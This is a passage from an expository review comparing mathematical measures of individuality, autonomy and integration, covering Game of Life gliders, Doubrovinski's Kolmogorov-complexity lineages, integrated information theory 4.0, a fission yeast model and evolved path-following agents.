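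Larger tests quickly become impractical. There are 202 ways to divide six variables into parts, 115,974 ways to divide ten, and more than 50 trillion ways to divide twenty. The calculation also needs the probability of every part. For three steps of Life on a seven-by-seven grid, Biehl and colleagues estimated that storing a probability for every combination of the 147 cell values would take around 10³⁰ petabytes. That estimate is too high for Life because its rule is deterministic, so the 49 starting cells determine all the others and only about 560 trillion histories can occur. The number of possible divisions is still prohibitive, and Biehl and colleagues suggest that formal proofs are more promising than calculation.

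This leaves one of their main motivations untested. When two gliders collide and one comes out, either the two have produced something new or one has absorbed the other and survived. Friston's method gives a separate partition for each moment, so it can't distinguish these cases. Local integration could in principle distinguish them, if the survivor's earlier and later stages made each other more probable than the alternatives did.

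### The glider as an organisation

In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Randall Beer instead examines the glider as a system that produces itself. According to Biehl and colleagues, Beer's later method treats the on and off values of cells as components, and the local transitions that produce the next values as processes, which fall into five classes. Together they form a network that shows which processes turn which components into which others. If the same relations recur later, the pattern is organisationally closed. Its boundary consists of the surrounding cells whose values must stay fixed for the relations to recur. A glider therefore includes some dead cells, since a live cell too close to it would break the cycle.

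Unlike a probability score, this explains why the glider is one thing, because the network shows how each stage produces the next. It also works on a single pattern without a search through every alternative. But Beer recognised that it is too strict. A glider that is disturbed and recovers a few steps later than usual counts as having lost its identity. One remedy is to require only that the pattern could return to closure, but a series of disturbances might then carry it further from the organisation that defined it. Another is to accept any kind of closure, but a blinker (a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical) could then turn into a glider and still be the same individual.

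Local integration avoids these choices because it doesn't require the later stages of an entity to resemble the earlier ones, so a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes can count as one entity. However, it doesn't test for self-maintenance, so the resting coin also counts as an entity.

### Can a finished pattern act?

A pattern is a record of what happened, so it already includes the results of anything the entity sensed or did. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, therefore compare each entity with others that could have occurred instead. An entity acts at a given time if another possible history contains an entity that meets three conditions:

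1. It occupies the same variables at that time.
2. Its surroundings at that time are identical.
3. It differs from the first entity at the next step.

The surroundings then can't determine which of the two futures will follow. Biehl and Polani show that, for an agent that always occupies the same variables, actions are possible exactly when H(S'|E) is above zero, the condition earlier called non-heteronomy. Patterns can also act by occupying different cells at the next step, which such an agent can't do.

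The definition is very permissive. A resting coin counts as acting at every moment, because the same table could hold a coin showing heads or one showing tails, and either would show the same face a moment later. Random events can also count as actions. Biehl and Polani find this counterintuitive, but they rely on the choice of entities, or on a future definition of goals, to exclude such events.

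One definition of perception groups all the entities that share the same past by what they do next. Two states of the surroundings count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for each of these next steps. For an agent with fixed variables, this definition reduces to the standard one. The causal blanket's sensory variable groups histories in much the same way.

For these probabilities to add up to 1, two entities with the same past must never diverge within a single history. Complete local integration, which Biehl and Polani mention as one way of choosing the entities, doesn't guarantee this. In the ring, "bulb 1 lit, then bulb 2 lit" and "bulb 1 lit, then bulb 2 lit and bulb 5 dark" are both entities. They begin identically, differ a second later and occur in the same history. A dividing cell is a more natural exception if each line of descent counts as an entity, because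 the mother followed by one daughter and the mother followed by the other have the same past.

### Telling two copies apart

Copies are also a problem for the score. Suppose the ring starts with two lit bulbs, always opposite each other. The path of either light scores 2 bits, and so does the pattern made of both paths. Local integration therefore gives no reason to count two lights instead of one, even though either light keeps going if someone switches the other off.

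Doubrovinski begins from this problem, which also arises for many running copies of one AI model. Doubrovinski measures content by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the record. This measure applies to a single string and needs no probabilities. But however complex a string is, a program that already has one copy needs only a few more bits to print another. The contents of two exact copies therefore can't show that they are two objects. Interventions can, because changing one copy affects only that copy's future.

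Doubrovinski defines a lineage as a series of regions, one for each time step, that satisfies two conditions at a threshold of k bits:

- **Continuity:** given the rule and the times, a program of at most k bits can work out each region's contents from the previous region's, and another can work backwards.
- **Integrity:** if an experimenter replaces the contents of one region, a program of at most k bits can recover the replacement from any later region. This must work for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, and a short program must also be able to locate the later region.

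Lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if a change to one can still reach another in recoverable form, either directly or through other lineages. An individual's contents can change completely, as long as they change slowly. Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one while someone stores the old ones and later builds a second ship from them. Before the planks come off, a change to the ship reaches both later ships. Afterwards, a change to the stored planks reaches only the rebuilt ship, and a change to the hull reaches only the repaired one. The original has split in two, and neither ship is more the original than the other.

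Two pairs of artificial rules show why the definition needs both information and intervention. In the first pair, two copies of a string stay still forever, and every cell also has a second, empty slot. Under one rule, anything placed in those slots stays put, while under the other it moves one cell to the right at each step. Because the slots are empty, the two histories are identical, and no measure that uses only the history could distinguish the rules. But if an experimenter fills the left copy's slots, the change eventually reaches the right copy only under the second rule.

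In the other pair, a string moves steadily to the right. One rule passes on the whole contents of each cell, and the other passes on only whether those contents include an odd number of ones. Doubrovinski chose a string that looks the same under both rules. Interventions also have effects in exactly the same places, but the second rule preserves only 1 bit per cell of what the experimenter put in. An investigator therefore has to measure how much of a change survives, as well as whether it has any effect.

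### One square becomes four

Doubrovinski's main results concern the parity rule, under which a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. Over two steps, each cell depends on the cells that two moves can reach. Moving right and then up leads to the same cell as moving up and then right, so that cell is counted twice and doesn't affect whether the total is odd. Only the four cells two places away in a straight line still count. Repeating the argument shows that after 4 steps, 8 steps or any higher power of two, a cell depends only on the four cells that many places away in a straight line. A pattern in a square with sides of q cells therefore becomes four exact copies whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least q.

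Between those times, the four squares moving outwards look scrambled, but each still determines the original pattern. Doubrovinski's paper proves that the squares are one individual at the start and four from step q onwards, because influence travels at most one cell per step and can't cross from one square to another. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction.

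The number of individuals also depends on the threshold k. If k is above about q² bits, the recovery program can contain the whole replacement, so a change to any of the squares counts as recoverable from all the others and the four merge into one. If k is too small, no program is short enough and there are no lineages. The split into four holds for values of k in between. For a square of ten cells by ten, this range is about 100 bits wide, minus some constants. Doubrovinski calls the width of this range persistence and treats it as a degree of individuality. The constants depend on the programming language and the proof doesn't give their values, so a small pattern might have no such range.

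Persistence also doesn't depend on the pattern in the square. The theorem holds for all contents, so a blank square splits into four individuals with the same persistence as those from an intricate square. Doubrovinski tried to identify preferred regions by requiring that changes to a region carry forward while changes to a narrow band around it don't. Under the parity rule, every region of the same shape gets the same result, wherever it is and whatever it contains. The method can therefore trace where a region's descendants go, but under this rule it can't show which region to trace.

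Doubrovinski requires regions to be connected, which excludes some false descendants. For example, the right half of the eastern copy and the left half of the western copy together contain the entire original, in a region of the right size. Doubrovinski calls such a combination a chimera. When the number of steps is a large enough power of two, every region that passes all the tests overlaps just one of the four copies and includes nearly all of it. The result is less clear-cut at other times. For a square of four cells by four, a computer search usually found exactly four squares of that size that determined the original, but it found sixteen at steps 12 and 20. Doubrovinski conjectures that the full set of descendant lineages still forms four individuals, but has proved it only for the four that move straight outwards.

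Doubrovinski doesn't test the method on Life's glider, which would be a harder case. A short program can describe a glider, and continuity barely helps locate such simple objects, because an empty region drifting across the grid also satisfies it. The method would have to rely on integrity, and a glider would probably fail that test at any demanding threshold. The parity rule never loses information about the square, but in Life most random fillings of a glider's few cells either die out or settle into debris that no longer shows what the filling was. Allowing only changes that a glider can survive would avoid this, but the experimenter would first need to know what makes something a glider, which is where Beer's analysis starts.

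## Where does integrated information theory draw a system's boundary?

A glider holds together partly because each cell's next state depends on the other cells. Integrated information theory (IIT) measures this kind of dependence. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, and its best-known claim is that a system whose parts form an irreducible causal whole has experiences. The mathematics doesn't depend on that claim. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* uses integrated information to describe autonomous agents, and says this doesn't require accepting the theory's inference about consciousness. Used this way, IIT gives a criterion for when several units count as one causal entity.

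### Two memories and a swap

Suppose two units each hold a random bit and keep it forever. Two other units also start with random bits but exchange them at every step, like the two species that swapped population sizes. In both pairs the present state fully determines the next one, so A* is 2 bits for each pair. Measuring self-prediction therefore doesn't distinguish a pair of independent memories from a pair in which each unit gets its next state entirely from its partner.

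A simple way to detect the difference is to compare what the whole predicts about itself with what its parts predict about themselves:

whole minus parts = I(S';S) − [I(S₁';S₁) + I(S₂';S₂) + …]

| Case (all figures in bits) | Whole | Sum of parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two isolated memories | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two units that swap states | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two isolated memories that always match | 1 | 2 | −1 |
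| Store of the last three coin tosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The measure gives sensible scores for the isolated memories and the swap. But when two memories always match, it subtracts their one shared bit twice, so the score is negative. The store of coin tosses scores as highly as the swap, even though the tosses only move through it in one direction.

Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, found similar differences among larger, though still small, systems that cycle repeatedly through all their possible states. Each system's current state perfectly predicts its next state, and each system has the highest possible A*, but the systems differ in how much their subsets specify about one another.

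### How IIT 4.0 finds a complex

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory, which uses interventions instead of observed statistics. Albantakis explains that a system left to itself may never enter some of its possible states, so an experimenter can find out how it would respond in those states only by putting it into them.

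The notation has changed between versions. In IIT 3.0, Φ determined a system's border. In IIT 4.0, a quantity called system integrated information, or φs, determines the border. Φ now stands for a total calculated afterwards from all the causes and effects that parts of the system specify, and the theory equates it with the amount of consciousness. An investigator who wants only the border can stop at φs, which takes five steps:

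1. Set the units to each of their possible states and record how likely each next state is. The resulting table is called the transition matrix.
2. Choose a candidate set of units and treat all the others as background. To find the candidate's effects, hold the background in its present state.
3. Find the next state that the candidate's present state selects most strongly, and the previous state that it points back to most strongly.
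4. Cut the candidate into parts by replacing connections between them with random noise. Look for the cut that loses least, relative to the most that a cut of that kind could lose. The loss from this cut is φs.
5. Compare φs across all the candidates that overlap. The one with the highest value is a complex. Remove its units and search the rest in the same way.

For effects, the third and fourth steps use these formulas:

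strength of selection = p × log₂(p / p₀)

loss from a cut = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of the selected next state given the present one, p₀ is its average probability over all possible present states, and p_cut is its probability after the cut. Similar formulas apply to causes, and φs is the smaller of the two losses, because a system must be irreducible in both directions of time.

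For the swapping pair, suppose A is on and B is off. The next state is certain to have A off and B on, so p is 1. The probability of that next state, averaged over the four possible present states, is 1/4, so the strength of selection is 2. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an "ibit", because it is a number of bits weighted by a probability. Replacing both connections with noise lowers the probability of that next state to 1/4 and loses 2 ibits. Replacing just one loses 1 ibit. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, and the rule breaks ties by taking the larger total loss, so φs is 2. Each unit alone has a φs of 0, because with its partner held fixed, its present state makes no difference to its next one. The pair is therefore a complex.

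A cut between the isolated memories loses nothing, so the pair has a φs of zero and each memory is a complex by itself. Integrated information theory separates the bacterium from the resting coin for the same reason, whereas self-prediction and several of its successors grouped them together. But the coin alone is still a complex of one unit, because its present face determines its next one.

The factor p in front of the logarithm penalises the addition of random elements. If a coin tossed afresh at every step is added to the swapping pair, the next state of all three has a probability of only 1/2, and the strength of selection falls from 2 ibits to 1. A second such coin would halve it again. A* would stay at 2 bits with either one coin or two.

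### Why one-way systems score zero

Albantakis and colleagues argue that a unit belongs to a system only if it affects the rest and the rest affects it. A cut in IIT 4.0 has a direction, so it can block one part's influence on another while leaving the reverse influence intact. Suppose influence runs from A to B to C, and only in that direction. Cutting C's influence on A and B then changes nothing, because C has none. Since φs is the loss at the weakest cut, φs is zero for this system.

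The same is true of every feed-forward system, meaning one in which no path leads from a unit back to itself. A set of several units can score above zero only if it is strongly connected, meaning that a path leads from each unit to every other. The store of three coin tosses therefore scores zero, although the whole-minus-parts measure gave it 2 bits. The shadow of the parked car also scores zero, whether or not the candidate includes the car, because the shadow affects neither its own next shape nor the car.

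### One border at a time

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the search with five networks of six units each. The networks all have the same amount of noise and start in the same state, with unit A on and the rest off, but they are wired differently.

| Wiring | Complexes |
|---|---|
| One unit is a bottleneck for all the others | A and B together; C, D, E and F separately |
| Three pairs with weak links between them | Each pair |
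| One-way ring | All six units |
| Lattice of units with different roles | All six units |
| The same lattice, slightly modified | A, B, E and F together as the first complex |

*Source: Albantakis and colleagues.*

The ring and the original lattice have the same border, but Φ is 7.65 for the ring and 11,452 for the lattice, because the lattice has many more groups of units with joint causes and effects. A small change in wiring can move a border abruptly. In the modified lattice, all six units together still have a positive φs, but a set of four has a higher one, so the six don't count as an entity.

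Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the highest-scoring of several overlapping sets exists as an entity. The rule is based on the claim that someone looking at a bedroom has one conscious experience of the scene and not a second, separate experience of its left half. Without this claim about consciousness, exclusion loses that support, and it doesn't suit biology well. Krakauer and colleagues allow an ant and its colony both to be individuals, but under exclusion at most one of them can be. A cell could be a unit within a larger complex, but it would not then be a complex itself. A biologist could reasonably use the theory's score without the exclusion rule.

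A complex also need not be doing anything. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, discuss a grid of logic gates that are all inactive. Its Φ increases without limit as the grid grows, because the calculation depends on what the gates would do if someone changed their states. They reply that any experience the grid had would be empty and unchanging, so it would be minimally conscious despite its high Φ. This reply may help the theory as an account of consciousness, but the idle grid still counts as a large causal entity.

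### The cell cycle of a yeast

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) used IIT 3.0 to look for causal borders in a model of fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. The model describes how the cell divides and has nine nodes, each standing for a protein that is either present or absent. Some proteins activate others and some inhibit them. Once a signal to divide arrives, the model goes through a sequence of nine states that matches the real cell cycle. Of its 512 possible states, 378 eventually lead to the same final state as this sequence.

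One protein, called SK, sends signals to the others but receives none, so it can't belong to any integrated set. The other eight, as a group, had a Φ of 0.431 in the final state. Only five of the possible groups had a Φ above zero, and three of these were local peaks: the full eight, a group of three with a Φ of 0.090, and a group of six with a Φ of 0.001. The full group was a peak in eight of the sequence's nine states. In the other state, Φ was undefined because the eight proteins can't reach that state without SK.

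The same group of three emerged from a separate test, in which Marshall and colleagues held each protein in turn at its final value and counted how many starting states then led to the end of the cycle. The number rose only for the three proteins in this group. This suggests that Φ can pick out parts that matter to how the cell regulates itself, and they predict that disabling all three genes in a real cell would have a larger effect than the sum of disabling each one alone. Under exclusion, though, the group wouldn't count as an entity, because it overlaps with the group of eight.

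The border around the eight is less impressive, because they are the largest strongly connected set in the model and anyone could have found them by following the arrows, without calculating Φ. Calculating Φ does add information about states outside the normal cycle. When only SK is active, for example, the only peak in Φ is a group of six. But the model already left out nearly everything else in the cell, including its membrane, so the study can't show whether Φ would separate a cell from its surroundings. Marshall and colleagues say that testing this would require a detailed model of a whole cell that includes variables from its environment.

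### Larger units

The yeast model treats proteins as units, but an investigator could also use atoms or whole cells. Under IIT, the investigator compares all scales and accepts the one with the highest score. One way to build larger units is black-boxing, which means grouping several elements and tracking only the group's output.

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* gives the example of a system of NOR gates, which turn on only when all their inputs are off. Φ was 0.453 for the individual gates, 0.080 when they were grouped into units averaging 2.75 gates, and 2.333 when they were grouped into units averaging 11 gates, with each of these larger units taking a majority vote of its inputs. The vast majority of groupings had a Φ of zero, so grouping gates into larger units doesn't automatically raise Φ.

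*A macro agent and its actions* (2020) examined a simulated agent with a small neural network and found that Φ peaked when the network was described in larger units. By IIT's standard, the agent is more of a causal entity at this larger scale than at the smaller one.

The comparison depends on which cuts the calculation allows. A cut can pass between any two small elements when each is its own unit, but it can't pass through a black box that counts as one unit. Grouping elements can therefore hide a system's weakest links and raise its score. To prevent this, IIT 4.0 requires a large unit to be more integrated than anything a subset of its elements could form. Without this requirement, Albantakis and colleagues write, it would be possible to "make something out of nothing". A black box made of several elements with no loops among them would fail this requirement, because its φs is zero. The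 study of the simulated agent came before IIT 4.0, so its result may not hold in the current version.

There is also a philosophical dispute about what a high score at a large scale would mean. *Integrated Information is not Causation* (Sánchez-Cañizares, 2023) discusses an imaginary frog with one neuron that detects bugs on the left and another that detects bugs on the right. A large predator sets off both neurons, and the frog escapes. Two frogs with one neuron each, sitting side by side, would also escape. Some defenders of IIT argue that the two neurons in the single frog jointly form a cause that the pair of frogs lacks, and that this refutes the view that all causation happens at the level of the smallest parts. Sánchez-Cañizares, who rejects that view for other reasons, thinks its supporters can reply that the frogs differ in how their neurons connect, and that a full account of the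 smallest parts already includes those connections. This reply seems right, but it doesn't count against using IIT to draw boundaries, since the difference in connections is real on either view.

### Sensors, motors and membranes

A complex can leave out an agent's sensors and motors. It must be strongly connected, so it excludes sensors that receive nothing from the network and motors that send nothing back to it. Adding the surroundings to the model would complete a loop from the motors through the world to the sensors, but the complex may still exclude the sensors and motors. Albantakis and colleagues expect that long loops that leave a dense network and return to it will usually stay outside the complex, because cutting the loop loses much less than cutting through the network. Their example is loops that run from the brain's cortex through deeper structures and back.

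A complex can have a different border from the organism that contains it. Friston counts the sensory and active states as part of the organism, but IIT will often exclude them from the complex. Marshall and colleagues accept that even a cell's membrane might be a background condition that helps the cell live without being part of its complex.

*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests defining an agent as an open physical system that has stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders and can perform actions that originate inside it. A complex's border is self-defined in the sense that no observer has to propose it. But the calculation applies to one state at a time, so the border may not be stable, and φs doesn't measure whether the system maintains it.

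### What the calculation requires

Exact calculation is possible only for very small systems. In *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, Hanson and Walker (2023) estimate that a full search under IIT 3.0 takes about 13ᵐ elementary calculations for a system of m units. That is about 816 million for the eight yeast proteins and about 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ for a network of 40 units. IIT 4.0 requires somewhat less calculation because it finds the border before calculating all the causes and effects inside. But 40 units still form about a trillion candidate sets, most of which can be cut in a vast number of ways.

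In 2019, Barrett and the complexity researcher Pedro Mediano raised a more basic objection, that Φ isn't well defined for physical systems in general. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. For example, a lamp might follow a repeating signal of on, on, off, off. If an investigator records only the lamp, its next state depends on its previous state as well as its present one, so no single set of transition probabilities is correct. Including the timer behind the signal in the model would solve the problem in this case. But IIT requires comparing descriptions at every scale, and a single description with this kind of memory leaves the comparison undefined. According to Barrett and colleagues, brains have such memory at the scales that researchers usually model.

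One possible repair is to assume that all past histories are equally likely. But for some processes, such as a random walk, in which a position keeps changing by chance, the result never converges as the assumed history gets longer.

IIT also has a problem with continuous quantities, because it gives every possible state equal weight. This is impossible for a quantity with no fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Studies of real brains use proxies, such as the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. When researchers tested several proxies on the same simple models, the proxies often moved in opposite directions.

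These problems are more serious for a theory of consciousness, which has to give one answer for every piece of matter, than for a criterion for boundaries, which does not. Albantakis and colleagues assume a finite number of states, discrete time steps and a complete description of the system, but accept that models in practice will be neither complete nor made of the smallest possible units. The calculation can still find a border within such a model, but another reasonable model of the same organism might have a different one.

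### Many values for one system

Even in a model that meets all of these requirements, IIT 3.0 often gives more than one answer. Calculating Φ requires first finding, for each group of units, the part of the system whose past or future that group constrains most irreducibly. Several parts often tie, with equal scores but different probabilities, and the probabilities affect Φ. In one step of the calculation for an AND gate and an OR gate connected to each other, Hanson and Walker show that choosing one tied part gives 5/36 and choosing another gives 5/72.

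They then wrote a program that follows every tied option to the end. It found 83 valid values of Φ for the two gates. Of ten published systems, only the swap described earlier, in which two units copy each other, had a unique value, which was 1. For three of the ten, the valid values included both zero and positive numbers, so the theory didn't determine whether those systems were integrated at all.

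One of those three was the yeast model's group of three proteins. Its Φ had 244 valid values, ranging from 0 to 0.83, and the published 0.090 was the one the standard software happened to select. The groups of six and eight proteins were too large to test, but Hanson and Walker expect similar results for them. Walker was also an author of the yeast study. The spread of valid values weakens that study's most interesting finding, because the match between the group of three and the independent test means little if the group's Φ could equally well be zero.

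Researchers have proposed several ways to break the ties. Choosing the largest or smallest of the tied parts doesn't help when they are the same size, as happens with three connected majority gates. Discarding all the tied parts gives a unique value, but that value is zero for the AND and OR gates, even though the gates clearly influence each other.

IIT 4.0 avoids this source of ambiguity when it draws a boundary, because φs depends only on the states of the whole candidate and not on the causes and effects of its subsets. Ties can still occur, and if the highest-scoring candidates tie and all overlap, the next best candidate with a unique score becomes the complex. This rule gives a definite answer, but it is odd that a perfect symmetry between two strong candidates can make a weaker one the entity.

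### The same behaviour without a loop

Because feed-forward systems score zero, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them is a causal entity by IIT's standard. Critics base what they call the unfolding argument on this fact. The push-button lamp's present state affects its next one, so it is a complex of one unit. For a run of ten seconds, a row of ten lamps could replace it. Each second, the next lamp in the row copies the one before it, or takes the opposite state if someone has just pressed the button. The most recently updated lamp always shows what the single lamp would have shown, but influence runs only forward along the row, so φs is zero for every set of lamps. The same method works for any network that runs for a limited number of steps, by making a new copy of every unit for each step and connecting each set of copies only to the next.

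The argument is a strong objection to IIT's claim about consciousness, because no test of behaviour could show that the original was conscious and the unfolded version wasn't. Albantakis and colleagues accept that systems with the same function can differ in consciousness and present this as an implication of their theory.

This is a weaker objection to IIT as a criterion for boundaries, because an experimenter who intervenes inside the two systems will find a difference. Reversing the single lamp by hand changes everything it shows from then on, whereas reversing an early lamp in the row has no later effect once the next lamp has copied it. Marshall and colleagues found a related difference in a less artificial case. A version of the yeast network with only the connections needed to reproduce the cycle goes through the same nine states as the full network, but its Φ is zero, and its largest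 integrated group is a local peak in only three of the eight states they could analyse. The connections it lacks help the full network return to its cycle after a disturbance, so in this model integration goes along with an ability to recover that a cell needs.

Still, an unfolded controller could steer a body towards food just as well as the original until it ran out of units, so a score of zero for the controller doesn't rule out an agent. If the investigator's model includes the environment, it also contains a loop through that environment, because the controller's actions affect what its sensors receive later. The controller has no loops of its own, so any complex of several units that included part of it would also have to include part of the environment.

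## Do the measures agree when applied to the same agents?

The unfolded controller is a thought experiment, but simulated evolution can produce networks close to it, some with loops between their units and some without, that do the same job. In the 2021 study, Albantakis evolved such networks and calculated measures of autonomy, integration and complexity for all of them. The results show whether agents that score highly on one measure also score highly on the others.

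### Ninety-seven path followers

Each agent is a small network of on/off units that follows a marked path. It has four or five sensors, at most four hidden units (which are neither sensors nor motors) and three motor units, which together make it go forward, turn, reverse or stay still. The units are deterministic, and the agent's genome specifies how they connect and which logical rule each follows, so evolution can change both. The motors don't feed back into the network, so any loops run among the hidden units.

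Agents earn a reward for each place they visit on the path and lose a quarter of a point for each step off it. Symbols along the path indicate whether to turn left or right. Each symbol always has the same meaning in the easiest condition, but the meanings change between trials in the other two, so agents benefit from working out and remembering what the symbols mean. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions in each condition.

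| Condition | Generations | Agents that completed every path | Average hidden units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed symbols | 50,000 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Two symbols, random meanings | 150,000 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Four symbols, random meanings | 150,000 | 16 | 3.4 |

*Source: Albantakis.*

Albantakis took one agent from the last generation of each run and analysed the 97 that completed every path, to compare agents that performed similarly well. All 97 also completed two paths that were new to them. Agents in the harder conditions did not necessarily remember the symbols, because an agent can complete a path in other ways if it takes extra steps. Two of the 16 four-symbol agents had no working symbol sensor.

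### What followed the task and what followed the wiring

Environment-conditioned autonomy (A) depended almost entirely on the task. Albantakis conditioned on the last four states of the sensors, which stood in for the environment. (In the paper, the label "A4" can mean either this measure or the four-symbol condition.) The score was close to zero with fixed symbols and about 1 bit in both of the other conditions, and it hardly varied among agents in the same condition. The bit is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean in the current trial. None of the successful four-symbol agents used both of the sensors that read the symbols, which may be why they needed no more memory than agents with two symbols.

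So A reflected what the task demanded but did not distinguish between agents that met the demand in different ways. The one-bit score may also result from the four-step window, since Albantakis notes that it might fall to zero if the calculation included more of the sensors' past.

Self-prediction (A*) differed between all three conditions, but it correlated at 0.99 with the plain entropy of the network's states. In a deterministic network, once the present state is known, only the sensors can make the next state uncertain, so for these agents A* measured almost nothing beyond how varied their activity was. A* and A correlated at 0.85. Since A barely varied within a condition, most of that correlation must come from differences between the conditions, so it is weak evidence that the two measures would rank agents on the same task in the same order.

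Albantakis also calculated an interventional version of A, setting the units to every possible state equally often instead of using the states that occurred during the task. Its correlation with the observational version was 0.70, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Unlike the observational version, it varied a good deal within each condition. Some of that variation may be irrelevant to how the agents behave during the task, because the interventions include states that should never occur there. For example, one sensor turns on when the agent is on the path and another when it is off the path, so the two should never be on together, but the network's response to that combination still affects the interventional measure.

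Integrated information (Φ) depended on the wiring. Albantakis used IIT 3.0, which gives a Φ of zero to any network whose hidden units have no loops between them. Such networks completed every path in all three conditions and made up most of the fixed-symbol agents, so the task did not require loops between units, even when the symbols changed meaning. But none of the 97 networks was strictly feed-forward, because each had at least one hidden unit that affected its own next state. A single unit of this kind can be a complex in IIT 4.0, so some of these zeros might become small positive numbers.

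The ranking of the conditions on one measure of complexity even reversed when Albantakis switched from observation to intervention. The measure counts the distinct sequences in a record of the network's activity, adjusted for how many would appear if the record were shuffled. Agents in the condition with two random symbols scored lowest on their activity during the task, but highest when Albantakis put the networks into every possible state and held the sensors fixed. Their networks were capable of more complex activity than they produced during the task.

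### Where an action comes from

A network can have plenty of internal structure and still act by reflex, if its motors respond mainly to its sensors. *When is an action caused from within?* measures this by looking for the cause of each action in the state of the network one step earlier. For a single motor unit, the strength of a possible cause is:

strength = log₂ [ p(earlier state, given what the motor did) / p(earlier state) ]

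The cause is the set of units with the greatest strength. Suppose a motor turns on only when a sensor and a hidden unit are both on. Before we know what the motor did, the probability that both were on is 1/4. Once we know that it turned on, the probability is 1, so the strength is 2 bits. Either unit alone has a strength of only 1 bit, so the pair is the cause.

The study applies this to an agent that catches or avoids falling blocks. In one move to the right, the first motor was off because a sensor and a hidden unit were both on, with a causal strength of 1.415 bits. The second motor was on because of the states of one sensor and two hidden units, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The same three units also caused the two motors' joint state, which added another 0.415 bits. Dividing each strength equally among the units involved gives the hidden units about 56% of the total. Another sensor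 was connected to both motors but did not help cause this move. It did help cause another move to the right seventeen steps later.

Agents that evolved with one sensor instead of two had a larger share of their actions caused by hidden units. Among agents with two sensors, those sorting a harder set of blocks had about the same share as those sorting the easy set, but had more units involved in causing each action. The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between the groups, so a wiring diagram alone wouldn't have shown these differences.

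Albantakis found that the share of the path-following agents' actions caused by hidden units varied widely within every condition and did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. For example, one fixed-symbol agent had a high share even though its Φ was zero and its interventional autonomy was low, while another had more interventional autonomy but a low share.

This lack of correlation doesn't show that the measure is the right one. The measure considers only the step immediately before the action, so if a hidden unit copies a sensor and passes the signal to a motor, it attributes the action entirely to the hidden unit, even though the action is a delayed reflex. The block-catching study partly addresses this by tracing the causes of the causes, for up to 15 steps or until only sensors remain. These chains went further back in the agents with one sensor and in those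 with the harder blocks, as expected if those agents relied more on memory. But the study doesn't settle whether a cause of a cause always counts as a cause of the action.

### Three kinds of autonomy

Albantakis distinguishes measures that describe what an agent is doing from those that describe how it does it. In this experiment, A belongs with the first kind, and Φ and the share of internally caused actions belong with the second. Albantakis also sorts the measures by the aspect of autonomy they capture:

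| Aspect | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | How far does the system determine its own states? | A*, A and their interventional versions |
| Closure | Is it a unit distinct from its surroundings? | nC, NTIC, Φ |
| Agency | Do its internal units cause its actions? | Share of actions caused by hidden units |

*Source: Albantakis.*

These headings explain some of the disagreement, since a system that determines its own states need not form a single unit. But measures under the same heading disagreed too. Environmental determination (nC) and NTIC varied little between conditions, and neither had a clear correlation with Φ. Albantakis points out that informational closure could be much the same for two independent modules as for one unified network, whereas Φ is designed to distinguish them. "Agency" also requires less here than in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition,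 since a Parkinson's tremor would pass the test used here.

Albantakis accepts that if mechanism matters, two systems with the same behaviour can have very different degrees of autonomy. That is reasonable if autonomy concerns how behaviour is produced. But A does not depend on an agent's wiring, which is an advantage for someone who only wants to know how much the agent depends on its current inputs.

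The experiment tested only tiny, deterministic networks that stay fixed throughout an agent's life and don't have to maintain themselves. More importantly for individuality, Albantakis knew from the start which units belonged to each agent. Calculating Φ involved a search for the most integrated set of units, but only among an agent's hidden units, of which there were at most four. No measure was used to find an agent in a larger world, so the results can't show which measure would identify an agent's boundary correctly.

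### Six measures of integration on the same networks

Even measures designed to capture the same property can disagree. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures of how far a system is more than the sum of its parts. All six use a system's observed activity, and none is the Φ of IIT 3.0. The simplest system they tested was a pair of nodes, where each node's next value was 0.4 times the sum of both current values, plus random noise. The researchers varied how similar the noise was at the two nodes.

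| Measure | What it calculates | As the noise becomes identical |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minus parts | Predictive information lost by splitting the system | Falls below zero |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information that the parts give only together | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based | Information lost by a decoder that ignores links between the parts | Falls to zero |
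| Geometric | Distance from the nearest model without those links | Stays the same |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between nodes | Falls to zero |

*Source: Mediano and colleagues.*

With independent noise, the whole-minus-parts formula gives 0.12 bits for this pair. As the noise becomes identical, the value falls towards −0.74 bits, turning negative for the same reason as it did with two memories that always match. Stochastic interaction rises instead, because it also counts the correlation that the shared noise creates between the nodes at a single moment. Mediano and colleagues wanted a measure that is high only when the parts are both distinct and connected. Two nodes with identical noise behave as one, so such a measure should fall to zero.

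The measures agreed more closely about which of six eight-node networks was the most integrated. A one-way ring came first or second on all six measures, and a network with every node connected to every other came last on all six. But this agreement may partly reflect how predictable each network was, because plain self-prediction ranked the networks in the same order as integrated synergy and the geometric measure.

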